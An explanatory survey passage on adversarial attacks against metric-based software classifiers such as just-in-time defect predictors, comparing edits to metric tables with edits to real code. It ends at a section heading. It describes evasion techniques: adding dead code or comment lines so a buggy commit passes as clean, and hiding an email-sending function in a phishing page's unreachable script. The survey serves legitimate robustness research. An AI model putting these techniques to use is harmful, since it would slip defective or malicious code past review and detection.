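# Changing Software Metrics versus Changing Code: When Is an Adversarial Example Against a Metric-Based Model Real?

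## How code becomes a row of metrics, and what an adversarial example is

A software metric is a number that a tool computes from source code or its history, such as how many lines a function has, how many decisions it contains, or how many people have worked on a file. Engineers have used metrics since the 1970s to find code that will be hard to test or is likely to fail. Researchers later began to feed them to machine-learning classifiers, which learn from past projects which combinations of values tend to go with problems. Such classifiers predict bugs, find duplicated code, and separate useful review comments from useless ones. Many of them take a table row of metric values as input, not the code itself.

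An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier's only input is a table of metrics, the quickest way to make an adversarial example is to alter the table. Researchers dispute whether the result is relevant to software, because a programmer can change the metrics only by editing the code.

### From a commit to a decision

A programmer submits finished work as a commit, a set of edits to one or more files. In just-in-time defect prediction, the prediction is made when the commit is submitted. A script computes a handful of metrics from the commit and the repository's history, and these form one row. A classifier turns the row into a probability that the commit introduces a bug, and the team acts on that probability. In *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability*, Awal, Rochan and Roy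 (2024) imagine a company that merges every commit the model rates clean and holds back the rest for review. A buggy commit that the model rated clean would reach production there without review.

Most of the metrics in use go back to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), in which Kamei, Shihab and colleagues examined more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. They computed 14 metrics for each change, covering its spread across the code, its size, its purpose, the history of the files and the experience of the author. For most projects, they identified the bug-introducing changes by tracing the lines replaced in each later bug fix to the commit that had last touched them. A logistic regression then estimated the probability that each change introduced a bug, with 0.5 as the cut-off for flagging it. On average, the models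 caught 64 percent of the bug-introducing changes (the recall), and 34 percent of the flagged changes did introduce a bug (the precision). In the open-source projects this came to 3.4 flagged changes a day, of which 1.3 introduced a bug, a rate that Kamei and colleagues thought developers could manage.

Six of these metrics recur throughout the dispute. The table gives each metric's meaning, its value in a sample commit from Awal and colleagues, and its standard deviation over the training data.

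| Metric | What it counts | Sample commit | One standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nd | Directories in which the commit modifies files | 1 | 14 |
| nf | Files that the commit modifies | 4 | 72 |
| la | Lines added | 25 | 8,377 |
| ld | Lines deleted | 0 | 5,592 |
| ndev | Developers who changed those files earlier | 4 | 10 |
| nuc | Distinct earlier commits that were the last to change those files | 1 | 229 |

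This small commit adds 25 lines across four files in one directory. The last row gives nuc as 1. In Kamei and colleagues' example, nuc is 2 because one commit was the last to change file A and another was the last to change files B and C. A value of 1 therefore means that the same commit was the last to change all four files, although four developers had worked on them. Awal and colleagues describe nuc more loosely as the number of unique changes to the modified files, which hardly fits their sample, since four developers would then have made a single change between them.

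The classifier's inputs are not always the raw counts. Kamei and colleagues divided lines added and deleted by the length of the file, took logarithms of every metric except the yes-or-no one, and dropped nd because it was strongly correlated with nf.

### Measuring a function

Other models evaluate code as it stands, regardless of its last change. Their rows contain metrics of size and structure. A short Python function illustrates the two best-known families of these metrics. It counts the delays in a list that exceed a limit and skips negative entries.

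```python
def count_late(days, limit):
    late = 0
    for d in days:
        if d < 0:
            continue
        if d > limit:
            late = late + 1
    return late
```

The function has eight lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 4. McCabe (1976) introduced this metric in *A Complexity Measure*, which represents a program as a graph. Each node is a block of statements that run in sequence, and each edge is a possible step from one block to another. Complexity is the number of edges minus the number of nodes plus 2p, where p is the number of separate routines. This function is one routine with six nodes (the first assignment, the loop test, the two `if` tests, the increment and the return) and eight edges, so its complexity is 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. McCabe also proved that the complexity of a structured program equals its number of decisions plus one. The loop and the two `if` statements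 are three decisions, which also gives 4.

A condition that joins two tests with "and" counts as two. Statements without a branch add nothing to the count, so the function would stay at 4 even with a hundred more assignments.

The metrics that Maurice Halstead proposed in his 1977 book *Elements of Software Science* do respond to such additions, because they count every symbol. Symbols are either operators, such as keywords and arithmetic signs, or operands, which are names and constants. If n is the number of distinct symbols and N is the total number of symbols, the volume is V = N log₂ n. This is the number of bits needed to write the program if every symbol has a code of the same length. Tools differ in what they count as an operator. Suppose we count keywords and signs, treat `for ... in` as one operator, and ignore brackets, commas and colons. The function then has 9 distinct operators,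 which occur 11 times, and 7 distinct operands, which occur 15 times. So n = 16, N = 26 and V = 26 × 4 = 104.

In clone detection, which asks whether two fragments of code are copies or near-copies, a row describes a pair. One option is to put the metrics of both fragments side by side. A cross-language data set that Awal and colleagues use has nine counts per fragment, among them loops, operators, operands and cyclomatic complexity, and hence 18 numbers per pair. The other option is to measure similarity directly. For BigCloneBench, a large collection of Java clones, they follow earlier work that turns each fragment into a sequence of types and compares the two sequences with six scores:

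- The Jaccard coefficient divides the number of elements the two have in common by the number of distinct elements in both together.
- The Dice coefficient divides twice the number in common by the sum of the two sizes.
- The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, and the Levenshtein ratio rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.
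- The Jaro similarity counts elements that match at nearby positions, with a deduction for those out of order. The Jaro-Winkler similarity adds a bonus for a shared beginning.

If two fragments have six distinct types each and share four of them, their Jaccard coefficient is 4/8 = 0.5 and their Dice coefficient is 8/12, or about 0.67.

### The feature mapping

Each of these procedures takes an object z, which may be a program, a pair of fragments or a commit with its history, and returns a row of numbers, φ(z). The function φ is the feature mapping. The real objects it takes make up the problem space (sometimes called the input space), and the rows it returns lie in the feature space. A classifier f is defined only on the feature space, so its prediction for a commit z is f(φ(z)).

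The mapping φ discards much of the information in a program. *Predictive Power of Two Data Flow Metrics in Software Defect Prediction* (Roman, Brożek and Hryszko, 2023) addresses the objection that several lines of a program can be switched without changing its number of lines, function calls or tokens. It adds a metric that can reflect the order of statements by counting the pairs in which one statement sets a variable and another uses it. In the sample function, replacing `>` with `>=` makes a delay exactly equal to the limit count as late, which may well be a bug. The line count, the complexity and all the Halstead values stay the same, so a classifier that uses only these metrics must give both versions the same answer. Since different programs can share a row, φ has no inverse in general, and finding a program for a given row is a separate problem, called the inverse feature-mapping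 problem.

A commit's row also depends on the tool that computes it. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used a large language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to extract metrics from code changes at Amazon's Prime Video. On 60 samples, its values had a correlation of 0.730 with those from conventional scripts. Kurup and colleagues argue that such noise does little harm when the same extractor is used for both training and prediction. That is a fair point about accuracy, but a commit still has no single set of metrics unless the extractor is specified.

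Metric-based models remain in use alongside models that read code, and which kind does better depends on the task. For single commits, *KG-Commit* (2026) still calls the 2013 change metrics standard, but notes that newer approaches build on pretrained code models. Of the six recent systems that *Refactoring ≠ Bug-Inducing* (2025) compares, three read only change metrics, one reads the code and the commit message, and two combine both kinds of input. One of the first three, LApredict, uses only the number of lines added. At Prime Video, Kurup and colleagues fed 28 features of each change to a decision-tree ensemble and reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.846, against 0.261 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six worked examples in its prompt. However, their data held only 149 risky commits, they had not yet deployed the tool, and stronger language models have appeared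 since. For whole files, by contrast, *From Illusion to Insight* (Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues, 2025) reports that neural networks that read code outperform metric-based models. It adds that much of the progress on whole files is illusory, because most files keep their label from one release to the next and a model can score well by memorizing it.

### Adversarial examples

Let x be a row that the classifier f labels correctly. An adversarial example is a row x′ = x + δ, where δ is small, f(x′) ≠ f(x), and the correct label is unchanged. Awal and colleagues state the last condition in terms of code, requiring that the change preserve the input's semantics or functionality. Anyone with access to the model can check whether the prediction has changed. Checking functionality is harder because it is a property of the program, not of the row of numbers that describes it.

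An attacker can change either the code or the metrics extracted from it. A problem-space attack edits the commit, and the script then extracts the metrics again. A feature-space attack overwrites the row of metrics without changing the commit. Awal and colleagues explain adversarial examples using edits to code, such as renaming variables or inserting statements that never run, but their experiments overwrite rows. Both kinds of attack are evasion attacks. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these from poisoning attacks, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process.

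How small is small? The literature has three common measures of δ:

- ℓ₀ is the number of metrics that change.
- ℓ₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change in any single metric.

Suppose an attacker takes the sample commit and raises ndev and nd by one standard deviation each, from 4 to 14 and from 1 to 15. No real commit could spread four files over fifteen directories, but this doesn't affect the measures. ℓ₀ is 2, ℓ₂ is √(10² + 14²), about 17.2, and ℓ∞ is 14. If the attacker instead raises only the lines added by one standard deviation, from 25 to 8,402, ℓ₀ falls to 1 while ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ both rise to 8,377. Which alteration is smaller therefore depends on the measure, and ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ depend heavily on the units unless the metrics are rescaled first. Awal and colleagues choose ℓ₀, reasoning that a reader can see any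 change to a table, so an attacker should at least change as few entries as possible.

Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can inspect the model's parameters and compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. A black-box attacker can only submit rows and see the model's outputs, so some black-box methods estimate a gradient from many queries, and others search by trial and error. Awal and colleagues call their attack black-box because it needs no parameters or gradients, but it does need the standard deviations of the training data to set the size of its changes, and an outsider would have to obtain or guess them.

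The metrics to change are chosen with three tools normally used to explain predictions. SHAP divides a prediction among the metrics by averaging each one's effect over different combinations of the others. LIME runs the model on many slightly varied copies of a row and fits a simpler model to the outputs. The simpler model's weights show which metrics mattered near that row. PyExplainer adapts LIME's idea to just-in-time defect prediction, and also gives threshold values and shows whether each metric raises or lowers the risk. For the sample commit, PyExplainer selected nd and ld. Changing these two metrics raised the risk predicted by a logistic regression from 33 to 54 percent, which changed its prediction from "clean" to "buggy".

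The usual summary of such an experiment is the attack success rate (ASR). Let X be the set of test rows that the model M classifies correctly, and x′ the altered version of each. Then

ASR = |{x ∈ X : M(x′) ≠ M(x)}| / |X|.

For a decision tree on a data set of mobile apps, Awal and colleagues report an ASR of 49.9 percent after changing the most important metric, 58.4 percent after changing two and 62.4 percent after changing three. The ASR counts flips in both directions equally, although the saboteur in their scenario needs a buggy commit to look clean. A flip in the other direction, as in the sample, makes a clean commit look buggy and takes up some of a reviewer's time. The formula also doesn't include φ, so a row counts as a success even if no program could have produced it.

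## The case for perturbing metrics under constraints

A researcher can exclude impossible rows without opening the code, by keeping the attack in the feature space and accepting only rows that obey the rules of the domain. For instance, a commit cannot touch more directories than files, so nd ≤ nf. This rule excludes the altered version of the sample commit, which had four files spread over fifteen directories.

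The usefulness of such rules depends on how three sets of rows are related. R contains the realisable rows, meaning those that permitted edits of the original commit would produce. P contains the rows of all possible commits, and C contains every row that satisfies the rules. If the rules hold for all possible commits, then R ⊆ P ⊆ C. A row outside C therefore cannot be realisable, and a tester can discard it without seeing any code. A row inside C may still lie outside R, so satisfying the rules is necessary but not sufficient for a row to be realisable.

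The main reason to accept this gap is that doing so saves work. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers keep building separate problem-space attacks for PDF files, malware, phishing pages and traffic signs, and say they know of no technique that works across domains. A constrained feature-space attack needs only a model, a table and a list of rules. It also works when the original objects are missing, as with the phishing data used in *CaFA*, which don't include the web pages.

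### Three kinds of constraint

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies that introduce 61 attacks on models with tabular input. They distinguish three kinds of constraint, each of which has a counterpart in software:

- Mutability constraints say which columns an attacker can change. Some change metrics describe the author's experience, and no edit to today's commit alters how many commits its author made before.
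- Structural constraints set the type and range of each column. The number of lines added is a whole number and never negative. Lowering it by one standard deviation in the sample commit would take it from 25 to −8,352.
- Inter-feature dependencies tie columns to one another. Some are inequalities, such as nd ≤ nf, and others are equations, such as V = N log₂ n for Halstead's volume. A row with the n and N of `count_late` but a volume of 120 instead of 104 describes no program.

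Of the 53 studies, 38 enforce structural constraints, 33 enforce mutability constraints, and 28 enforce dependencies between columns. Only 13 enforce all three. Five enforce only structural constraints, which would allow an impossible combination such as four files in fifteen directories, because each number is valid on its own.

Someone also has to supply the rules. Of the 19 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues found to enforce dependencies explicitly, 14 used handwritten rules and five extracted them from data. Handwritten rules suit software metrics better than most tabular data, because many relations between metrics follow from their definitions. Only six of the 53 studies considered the separate requirement that the correct label stay the same after the change.

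### How attacks enforce the rules

A mask that stops the attack from changing certain columns is enough to enforce mutability. Rounding and clipping enforce types and ranges. Dependencies are harder to enforce, because a valid change in one column may become invalid when another column changes.

Most gradient-based attacks on tables adapt a method from computer vision, and projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual starting point. It uses the loss L, a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. Each round shifts every column by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, and an operation Π then returns the row to the permitted budget:

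x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL)).

A penalty is the simplest way to add dependencies. The rule nd ≤ nf becomes the quantity max(0, nd − nf), which is 0 for a legal row and 11 for four files in fifteen directories. If vₖ measures the violation of rule k, the attack maximizes

L(f(x′), y) − λ Σₖ vₖ(x′),

where y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the rules. This guarantees nothing. If breaking a rule raises the loss by more than the penalty costs, the best row by this formula is an illegal one.

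Repair replaces an illegal row with a nearby legal one, often after each step. It works well for equations. Suppose a step raises N for `count_late` from 26 to 30 and leaves n at 16. The repair then makes the row consistent again by recalculating the volume as 30 × 4 = 120. Inequalities are harder to repair because there can be more than one way to satisfy them. For example, a row with too many directories becomes legal either by lowering nd or by raising nf.

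A constraint solver can handle many rules at once. The attack translates the rules into logical formulas, holds most columns at their perturbed values and leaves a few free. The solver then searches for values of the free columns that satisfy every formula. Any row it returns follows the rules, but the formulas do not include the classifier, so the classifier may return to its original prediction on the repaired row.

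Genetic search keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and retains the fittest. It needs only the model's outputs, not gradients, so it also suits decision trees, which have no useful gradient, and rules that cannot be differentiated. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) describe one such attack, MOEVA, whose fitness function favors a large classification error, a small perturbation and few constraint violations. Genetic search is slow, so their Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) begins with CAPGD, a version of PGD with penalties and repair, and runs MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails.

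Thirteen studies in the review use a looser approach, mostly training a generative model on real rows and expecting its output to respect the same dependencies. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a finding that up to 99 percent of the rows from such models broke the rules of their domain, so this approach is a poor substitute for checking the output against those rules.

### Do the benchmarks contain software metrics?

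Simonetto and colleagues used CAA to test more than 200 models on five data sets, each with between 7 and 360 explicit rules. The results varied widely. Under attack, the accuracy of a normally trained TabTransformer (a neural network for tables) fell from 69.5 to 7.9 percent on credit applications and from 93.6 to 8.9 percent on phishing addresses, but only from 95 to 94 percent on malware.

Simonetto and colleagues also compared CAA with attacks that ignored the rules. For normally trained models, robustness to the unconstrained attacks had no relation to robustness under the rules, so results from perturbing their metrics freely are not even a rough guide to the constrained case. They add that ignoring the rules overstates robustness. They assume a monitoring system that quarantines illegal rows, so an attack that produces mostly illegal rows achieves little, even though it has more rows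 to choose from.

The five data sets cover botnet traffic, credit applications, malware, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients, and none contains software metrics. The malware set describes programs, but through 24,222 features chosen to detect malicious software. The 61 data sets that Dyrmishi and colleagues list do not include software metrics either. Their search required the phrase "tabular data", which a paper on defect prediction may not use, and the study by Awal and colleagues is not among the 53 studies they reviewed. They also excluded attacks that act before feature extraction, so their review cannot show how constrained rows compare with edited objects.

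One benchmark, *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), does include software metrics. It tests five attacks against four models on 11 data sets. One of these is jm1, a NASA data set well known in defect prediction, which has 10,885 rows and 21 numerical columns of line counts and McCabe and Halstead metrics. All five attacks come from computer vision. Three (FGSM, BIM and PGD) limit the largest change in any column, and the other two (DeepFool and C&W) search for a small change in straight-line distance. No rule keeps the columns consistent with one another.

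On jm1, several attacks went from almost no effect to almost complete success once the budget passed a certain size. He et al. interpret this as a critical weak point in the feature space. However, their standard budget for FGSM, BIM and PGD lets every column move by 30 percent of its range, and on the numerical data sets these attacks usually changed 80 to 100 percent of the columns. Nothing in the attacks keeps Halstead volume equal to N log₂ n. The jump could equally mark the point where the altered rows stop describing possible programs, and the experiment does not test which explanation is right.

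He and colleagues do measure how unusual the altered rows are, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations between columns into account. They count a row as an outlier if it lies too far from the data. On census data, all or nearly all of the rows altered by FGSM, BIM and PGD were outliers, compared with 14 to 34 percent for C&W. An outlier is only a warning sign, though, because a real commit can be unusual too. The only benchmark with software metrics therefore doesn't enforce dependencies, as some of the others do.

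### CaFA: rules mined from the data

Writing rules by hand requires domain knowledge. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed CaFA to extract most of them from the table automatically. CaFA first mines the rules, then perturbs the row, and finally repairs it.

The mined rules are denial constraints, a form that comes from database research. Each one lists comparisons that must not all hold at once for a pair of rows x and x′:

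for all x, x′: not (p₁ and p₂ and … and pₘ).

Every p compares a column of x with a column of x′. During an attack, x is the perturbed row and x′ is a training row. The mining algorithm, FastADC, accepts rules with a violation rate of up to 1 percent, so that a few malformed rows do not eliminate a useful rule. CaFA then ranks the rules, preferring those that are short, well supported by the data and rarely broken. In most experiments it kept 5,000 rules, each paired with the training row that fitted it best.

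To save time, Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed comparisons only within the same column, which rules out nd ≤ nf because it compares two different columns. The closest available rule would be "not (nf ≤ nf′ and nd > nd′)". If x′ is a commit with four files in four directories, the rule excludes four files in fifteen directories, which is impossible anyway. But if x′ has ten files in one directory, the rule also excludes four files in two directories, which is an ordinary commit. The rule is therefore false in general, and FastADC would accept it only if such pairs were rare. A person who knows the definitions can write nd ≤ nf in a few seconds.

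The perturbation stage, TabPGD, adapts PGD to columns of different types and scales. It starts from a random point near the original row and takes up to 100 steps. Each step moves a numerical column by an amount proportional to the column's range, in the direction that raises the loss. TabPGD rounds whole-number columns. For a categorical column, it adds up the gradients over the steps and picks the category with the largest total. It then clips every value to its legal range and to the budget, and stops as soon as the prediction is wrong.

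CaFA measures the size of a perturbation by the largest change relative to a column's range, maxᵢ |δᵢ|/Rᵢ, which may not exceed 1/30, and by the number of changed columns (ℓ₀), which should be as small as possible. To reduce the number of changed columns, an extension called CWL0 runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run, it computes the score gᵢδᵢ/Rᵢ for each column i, where gᵢ is the gradient for that column, and freezes the column with the lowest score because it contributed least to the error.

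The range is a questionable basis for limiting changes to software metrics because a few enormous commits can make it very wide. If the largest commit in the training data added 30,000 lines, a change of 1,000 lines would be within the budget. The sample commit could grow from 25 lines to 1,025 and still count as slightly altered.

In the last stage, the Z3 solver corrects any row that breaks a mined rule. CaFA lets Z3 change the least constrained columns first, and uses binary search to find the smallest number of columns it needs to free, up to half of them. CaFA also includes the types, the ranges and the cost limit in the formulas it gives Z3.

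Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the attacks on datasets of phishing pages, bank customers and census records. The table shows the percentage of test rows that an ordinary neural network misclassified and that satisfied the mined rules. C-PGD is an earlier version of PGD with a penalty, and MoEvA2 is the form of the genetic search they tested.

| Attack | Rules available to it | Phishing | Bank | Census |
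|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| C-PGD | Mined rules, as a penalty | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MoEvA2 | Mined rules, in the fitness function | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CaFA before repair | Types and ranges | 47.4 | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| CaFA after repair | Types, ranges and mined rules | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

The results for PGD are the clearest evidence against unconstrained perturbation. PGD caused the model to misclassify every row in all three data sets, a 100 percent success rate when constraints are ignored, but fewer than one in twenty of the perturbed rows satisfied the constraints. The penalty in C-PGD helped little on the phishing and bank data, where C-PGD still caused misclassification almost every time, but mostly with rows that violated the constraints.

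On phishing, repair raised the share of rows that obeyed the rules from 49.6 to 93.3 percent but lowered the share that misled the model from 94.0 to 63.5 percent. Changing fewer columns helped even without mined rules. TabPGD alone reached 19.3 percent on phishing, and adding CWL0 raised this to 47.4 percent. Awal and colleagues also change as few metrics as possible, but they do so to make the change harder to notice. The CaFA result suggests a better reason, since changing fewer columns leaves fewer dependencies to break.

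### How good are the mined rules?

These percentages depend on the rules as well as the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of rules by its completeness, the share of real rows that satisfy it, and its soundness, the share of deliberately corrupted rows that it catches. For the bank data, the 5,000 rules had a completeness of 88.3 percent and a soundness of 75.1 percent. Adding rules does not improve both measures. A set of 3.5 million caught every corrupted row but accepted only 14.4 percent of real ones.

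An older mining method, based on an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, produced 51,000 rules that accepted 99.1 percent of real rows but caught only 7.9 percent of corrupted ones. With the same data and network, CaFA succeeded on 87.8 percent of the bank rows under those weak rules, compared with 27.3 percent under the denial constraints. Ryan Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded in 2021, using rules of Valiant's kind, that constraints make models considerably more robust. Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute this because their attack did much better under such rules, but their results also show that stricter rules reduce success. A constrained success rate therefore means little unless the author also reports how many impossible rows the rules accept.

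Even the reference rules used to measure soundness partly reflect patterns that just happen to hold in the data. Under one rule, a bank customer with an administrative job has a secondary education. Every customer in the table fits it, but a clerk can have a university degree. The same could happen with commits. If every training commit with more than 1,000 added lines touched at least five files, rule mining could produce a rule that large commits always touch several files. Any programmer can break that rule by pasting a long table into a single file. Rules mined from past commits therefore exclude the unusual commits that an attacker has good reason to make.

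Rules can also be too permissive. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by trying to edit 11 real phishing pages by hand to match the altered rows. At best, they succeeded with about 55 percent. One page needed an address one character longer, with one digit fewer, and a function that sends data by email. They put the function in a part of the script that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before. Programmers can similarly change a metric by adding dead code.

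In this test, the mined rules lost their advantage and did no better than changing as few columns as possible. They had missed subtle dependencies between the proportions of different kinds of links, so some repaired rows still described pages that nobody could build. Eleven pages are a small sample, but no other part of the CaFA study compares rows with real objects.

Correct rules would not guarantee that a code change can produce the new metrics either, because they apply to commits in general and the attacker starts from a particular one. Suppose an attack changes nd in the sample commit from 1 to 4 and leaves nf at 4. The new row satisfies nd ≤ nf, and some other commit may well have these values. But this commit's four files are all in one directory. To produce the new row without moving files, the programmer would have to drop the changes to three of them and edit unrelated files in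 three other directories. The commit might then no longer serve its purpose, and ndev and nuc would have to be recomputed from the histories of the new set of files.

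## The case for changing the code itself

An attacker who edits the code first and then extracts the metrics needs no rules about which rows of metrics are realisable, because the edited code exists and produced the new row. But the attacker gives up the convenient mathematics of the feature space. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) explains why that mathematics fails for programs, what conditions a real edit must satisfy, and when an altered row can stand in for an edited program.

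### No way back from a row to a program

A feature-space attack produces a target row of metric values, x + δ*, but the attacker must still find code that has those values, which is the inverse feature-mapping problem. The problem can have several solutions. For example, `count_late` and its faulty `>=` version share the same row. It can also have no solution, as when a row requires four files to be in fifteen directories.

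Nobody can invert the internal features of an image classifier either, but there the chain rule helps. If φ is differentiable, then

gradient for the pixels = J(z)ᵀ · gradient for the features,

where the matrix J(z) holds the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. The attacker can calculate how to change the pixels without inverting anything. Programs have no such matrix, because there is nothing halfway between `>` and `>=` and no way to insert a hundredth of an `if`. A gradient may indicate that a higher complexity would mislead the classifier, but it doesn't supply the statement to insert.

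The forward direction is also hard to predict. Anyone can compute φ for a finished edit, but one changed statement can alter many features in the row. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, call this combination the problem-feature space dilemma. In practice, an attacker has to try edits, extract the features again and keep the edits that help.

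### Four constraints on a real edit

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the cyclomatic complexity of `count_late` and inserts a check just before its last line:

```python
    if late < 0:
        late = 0
```

The count starts at zero and only goes up, so the inner statement never runs. Write T for a sequence of edits and T(z) for the edited object. Pierazzi and colleagues require an attack to specify four things in advance:

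- The available transformations (𝒯) are the edits that the attacker can make automatically. Some attacks only add code and never remove any. The inserted check would be allowed under that limit.
- Preserved semantics (Υ) is a set of tests on which the original and the edited object must behave alike. Pierazzi and colleagues use tests because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Here the tests would run both versions on many lists and compare the counts.
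- Plausibility (Π) means that the object looks genuine to a person, and checking it usually takes human judgment. A reviewer might call the inserted check pointless, but programmers do write such checks.
- Robustness to preprocessing (Λ) means that automatic steps before classification do not undo the edit. If a tool worked out that `late` is never negative and deleted the check, the row would return to its old values.

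Formally, the last constraint, robustness to preprocessing, requires A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A. This is stricter than necessary for metrics. A formatter that replaces tabs with spaces violates the equation because it changes the file, even though line counts and complexity stay the same. It would be enough for the prediction to stay wrong after A. The extended version of the work, by Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), replaces this constraint with "absent artifacts", which shifts the emphasis from particular cleaning tools to the traces an edit leaves behind.

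Pierazzi and colleagues write Γ for the four constraints together and T(z) ⊨ Γ for an edited object that satisfies them. Γ determines a set Ω of constraints on the row. If the attacker can only add code, for instance, Ω rules out a lower line count. But Ω cannot contain everything in Γ, because a row doesn't record whether the function still returns the right answer. For example, a row with two lines, a complexity of 1 and a Halstead volume of 8 satisfies every rule for rows, but it belongs to a function that returns a constant. `count_late` needs four symbols just for `def`, its name and its two parameters, so no function that small can do its job.

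### Side-effect features

The attacker wanted to change only the complexity, but the check also changed the other metrics. An `if` needs something to compare and a statement to control, and these add lines and symbols. Pierazzi and colleagues call such by-products side-effect features and collect them in a vector η. If x = φ(z) is the original row and δ* the wanted change, then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ* + η, so η = φ(T(z)) − x − δ*.

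The values for `count_late` follow from the earlier counting rules, where N is the total number of symbols. The check adds seven symbols, all already in the function, so the number of distinct symbols stays at 16.

| Row | Lines | Complexity | N | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 8 | 4 | 26 | 104 |
| Wanted, x + δ* | 8 | 5 | 26 | 104 |
| After the edit, x + δ* + η | 10 | 5 | 33 | 132 |
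| Side effects, η | 2 | 0 | 7 | 28 |

Side effects can decide whether an attack works. For example, a crude classifier might label a function risky if its complexity minus N/10 is above 1.8. The original function scores 4 − 2.6 = 1.4 and counts as clean. The wanted row scores 5 − 2.6 = 2.4, so the feature-space attack succeeds. But the edited function scores 5 − 3.3 = 1.7, so it still counts as clean. The attacker can fix this by shortening `late = late + 1` to `late += 1`, which removes two symbols and leaves the number of distinct symbols at 16. This raises the score to 5 − 3.1 = 1.9 and changes the label to risky.

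Here η worked against the attacker, but it can also help because it follows no particular direction of the gradient. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two cases. If the attacker has already found the permitted row that most misleads the classifier, side effects can only weaken the result or leave it unchanged. If the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, side effects may move the row further past the boundary or back across it.

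The same insertion can have different side effects in another function. If that function contains no `<`, the check adds a distinct symbol, which further increases the function's volume. In a commit, editing a file in another directory to raise nd also raises nf and may change the history metrics ndev and nuc.

Pierazzi and colleagues compare η to a projection, the operation PGD uses to bring a row back within its permitted budget. The comparison is helpful but limited, because PGD can compute its projection from the budget's formula, whereas Γ has no formula. An attacker usually learns η only by making the edit and measuring the result.

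### When a row can stand in for a program

For a target class t, let m(x) be the highest score of any other class minus the score of t. Ignoring ties, the classifier predicts t exactly when m(x) < 0. A problem-space attack tries to minimize m(φ(T(z))) over edits T for which T(z) satisfies Γ.

The first theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues makes a feature-space solution necessary for a problem-space attack:

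if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and m(φ(T(z))) < 0, then some δ ⊨ Ω has m(x + δ) < 0.

The proof is by contradiction, but the argument can be stated directly. If a sequence of edits succeeds and each edit shifts the row by δₖ, the final row is x + δ†, where δ† is the sum of the shifts. Since Γ is at least as strict as Ω, δ† satisfies Ω. This row is therefore a successful feature-space attack.

This gives testers a quick preliminary test. If Ω admits every row that a valid edit could produce, and no permitted change to the row alters the prediction, then no valid edit will alter it either. Many feature-space attacks work under tighter limits. The inserted check changes four metrics, so an attack that may change at most three cannot reach the resulting row. Rules mined from past commits can also exclude real edits. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore regard a limit on feature perturbation as less relevant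 when the attacker edits real objects.

A search can also miss solutions that exist. Let F be the share of test rows for which some permitted perturbation works, and P the share for which some valid edit works. The theorem gives P ≤ F. An experiment that edits code therefore measures at most P. An experiment that alters rows measures at most F, and its result can be above or below P. A low success rate on rows does not prove robustness to edits unless the search covered every permitted perturbation.

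The other theorem states when a feature-space solution is also sufficient. It requires that such a solution exists and that

for every δ ⊨ Ω there is a T with T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

Valid edits must be able to produce every permitted row exactly, with no side effects, which means every row in C must also be in R. If they can, the attacker can find a successful row and make the edit that produces it.

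To prove that such an attacker succeeds, Pierazzi and colleagues assume that for each feature there is a transformation that changes it by any amount and leaves the others alone. The attacker applies one for every feature in δ*. Images nearly meet this assumption because an attacker can set each pixel independently. Software metrics often violate it by definition. Halstead volume, for example, can't change while n and N stay fixed. The single-feature assumption therefore differs from the requirement above when Ω ties features together, although Pierazzi and colleagues present the two as equivalent. An edit that changes n, N and volume consistently might reach a permitted row that no series of single-feature steps could.

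A particular attack needs to reach only one row of metric values that fools the model. Pierazzi and colleagues require all such rows to be reachable because the attacker may not know which edit leads to a given row. For code, even the weaker requirement can be impossible to meet. A working statement adds several symbols at once, and a row may match many programs, none of which still does what the original did.

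A feature-space attack can still be realistic if it changes only features that code edits can set freely without affecting the rest. Lines added (la) is a good candidate, at least for increases. If the extractor counts comments, as a plain line-by-line comparison does, adding comment lines to the four files of the sample commit raises la without changing nd, nf, ndev or nuc. For LApredict, the defect predictor that uses only the number of lines added, raising that number in the row is therefore a reasonable substitute for editing the commit, until the comments become implausibly long or a tool strips them out. The same argument does not cover a model that uses all 14 change metrics.

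An attacker who doesn't fully control the features may still be able to evade the classifier, but has to search for a way to do it. One approach starts from approximate knowledge of which edits move the row along the gradient. Another mutates the object, observes the classifier's response and learns from it. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework on Android malware detection with a data set of 170,000 apps, and found that working programs could evade detection on a large scale. Quiring and colleagues studied a case closer to software metrics.

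### Forging a programmer's style

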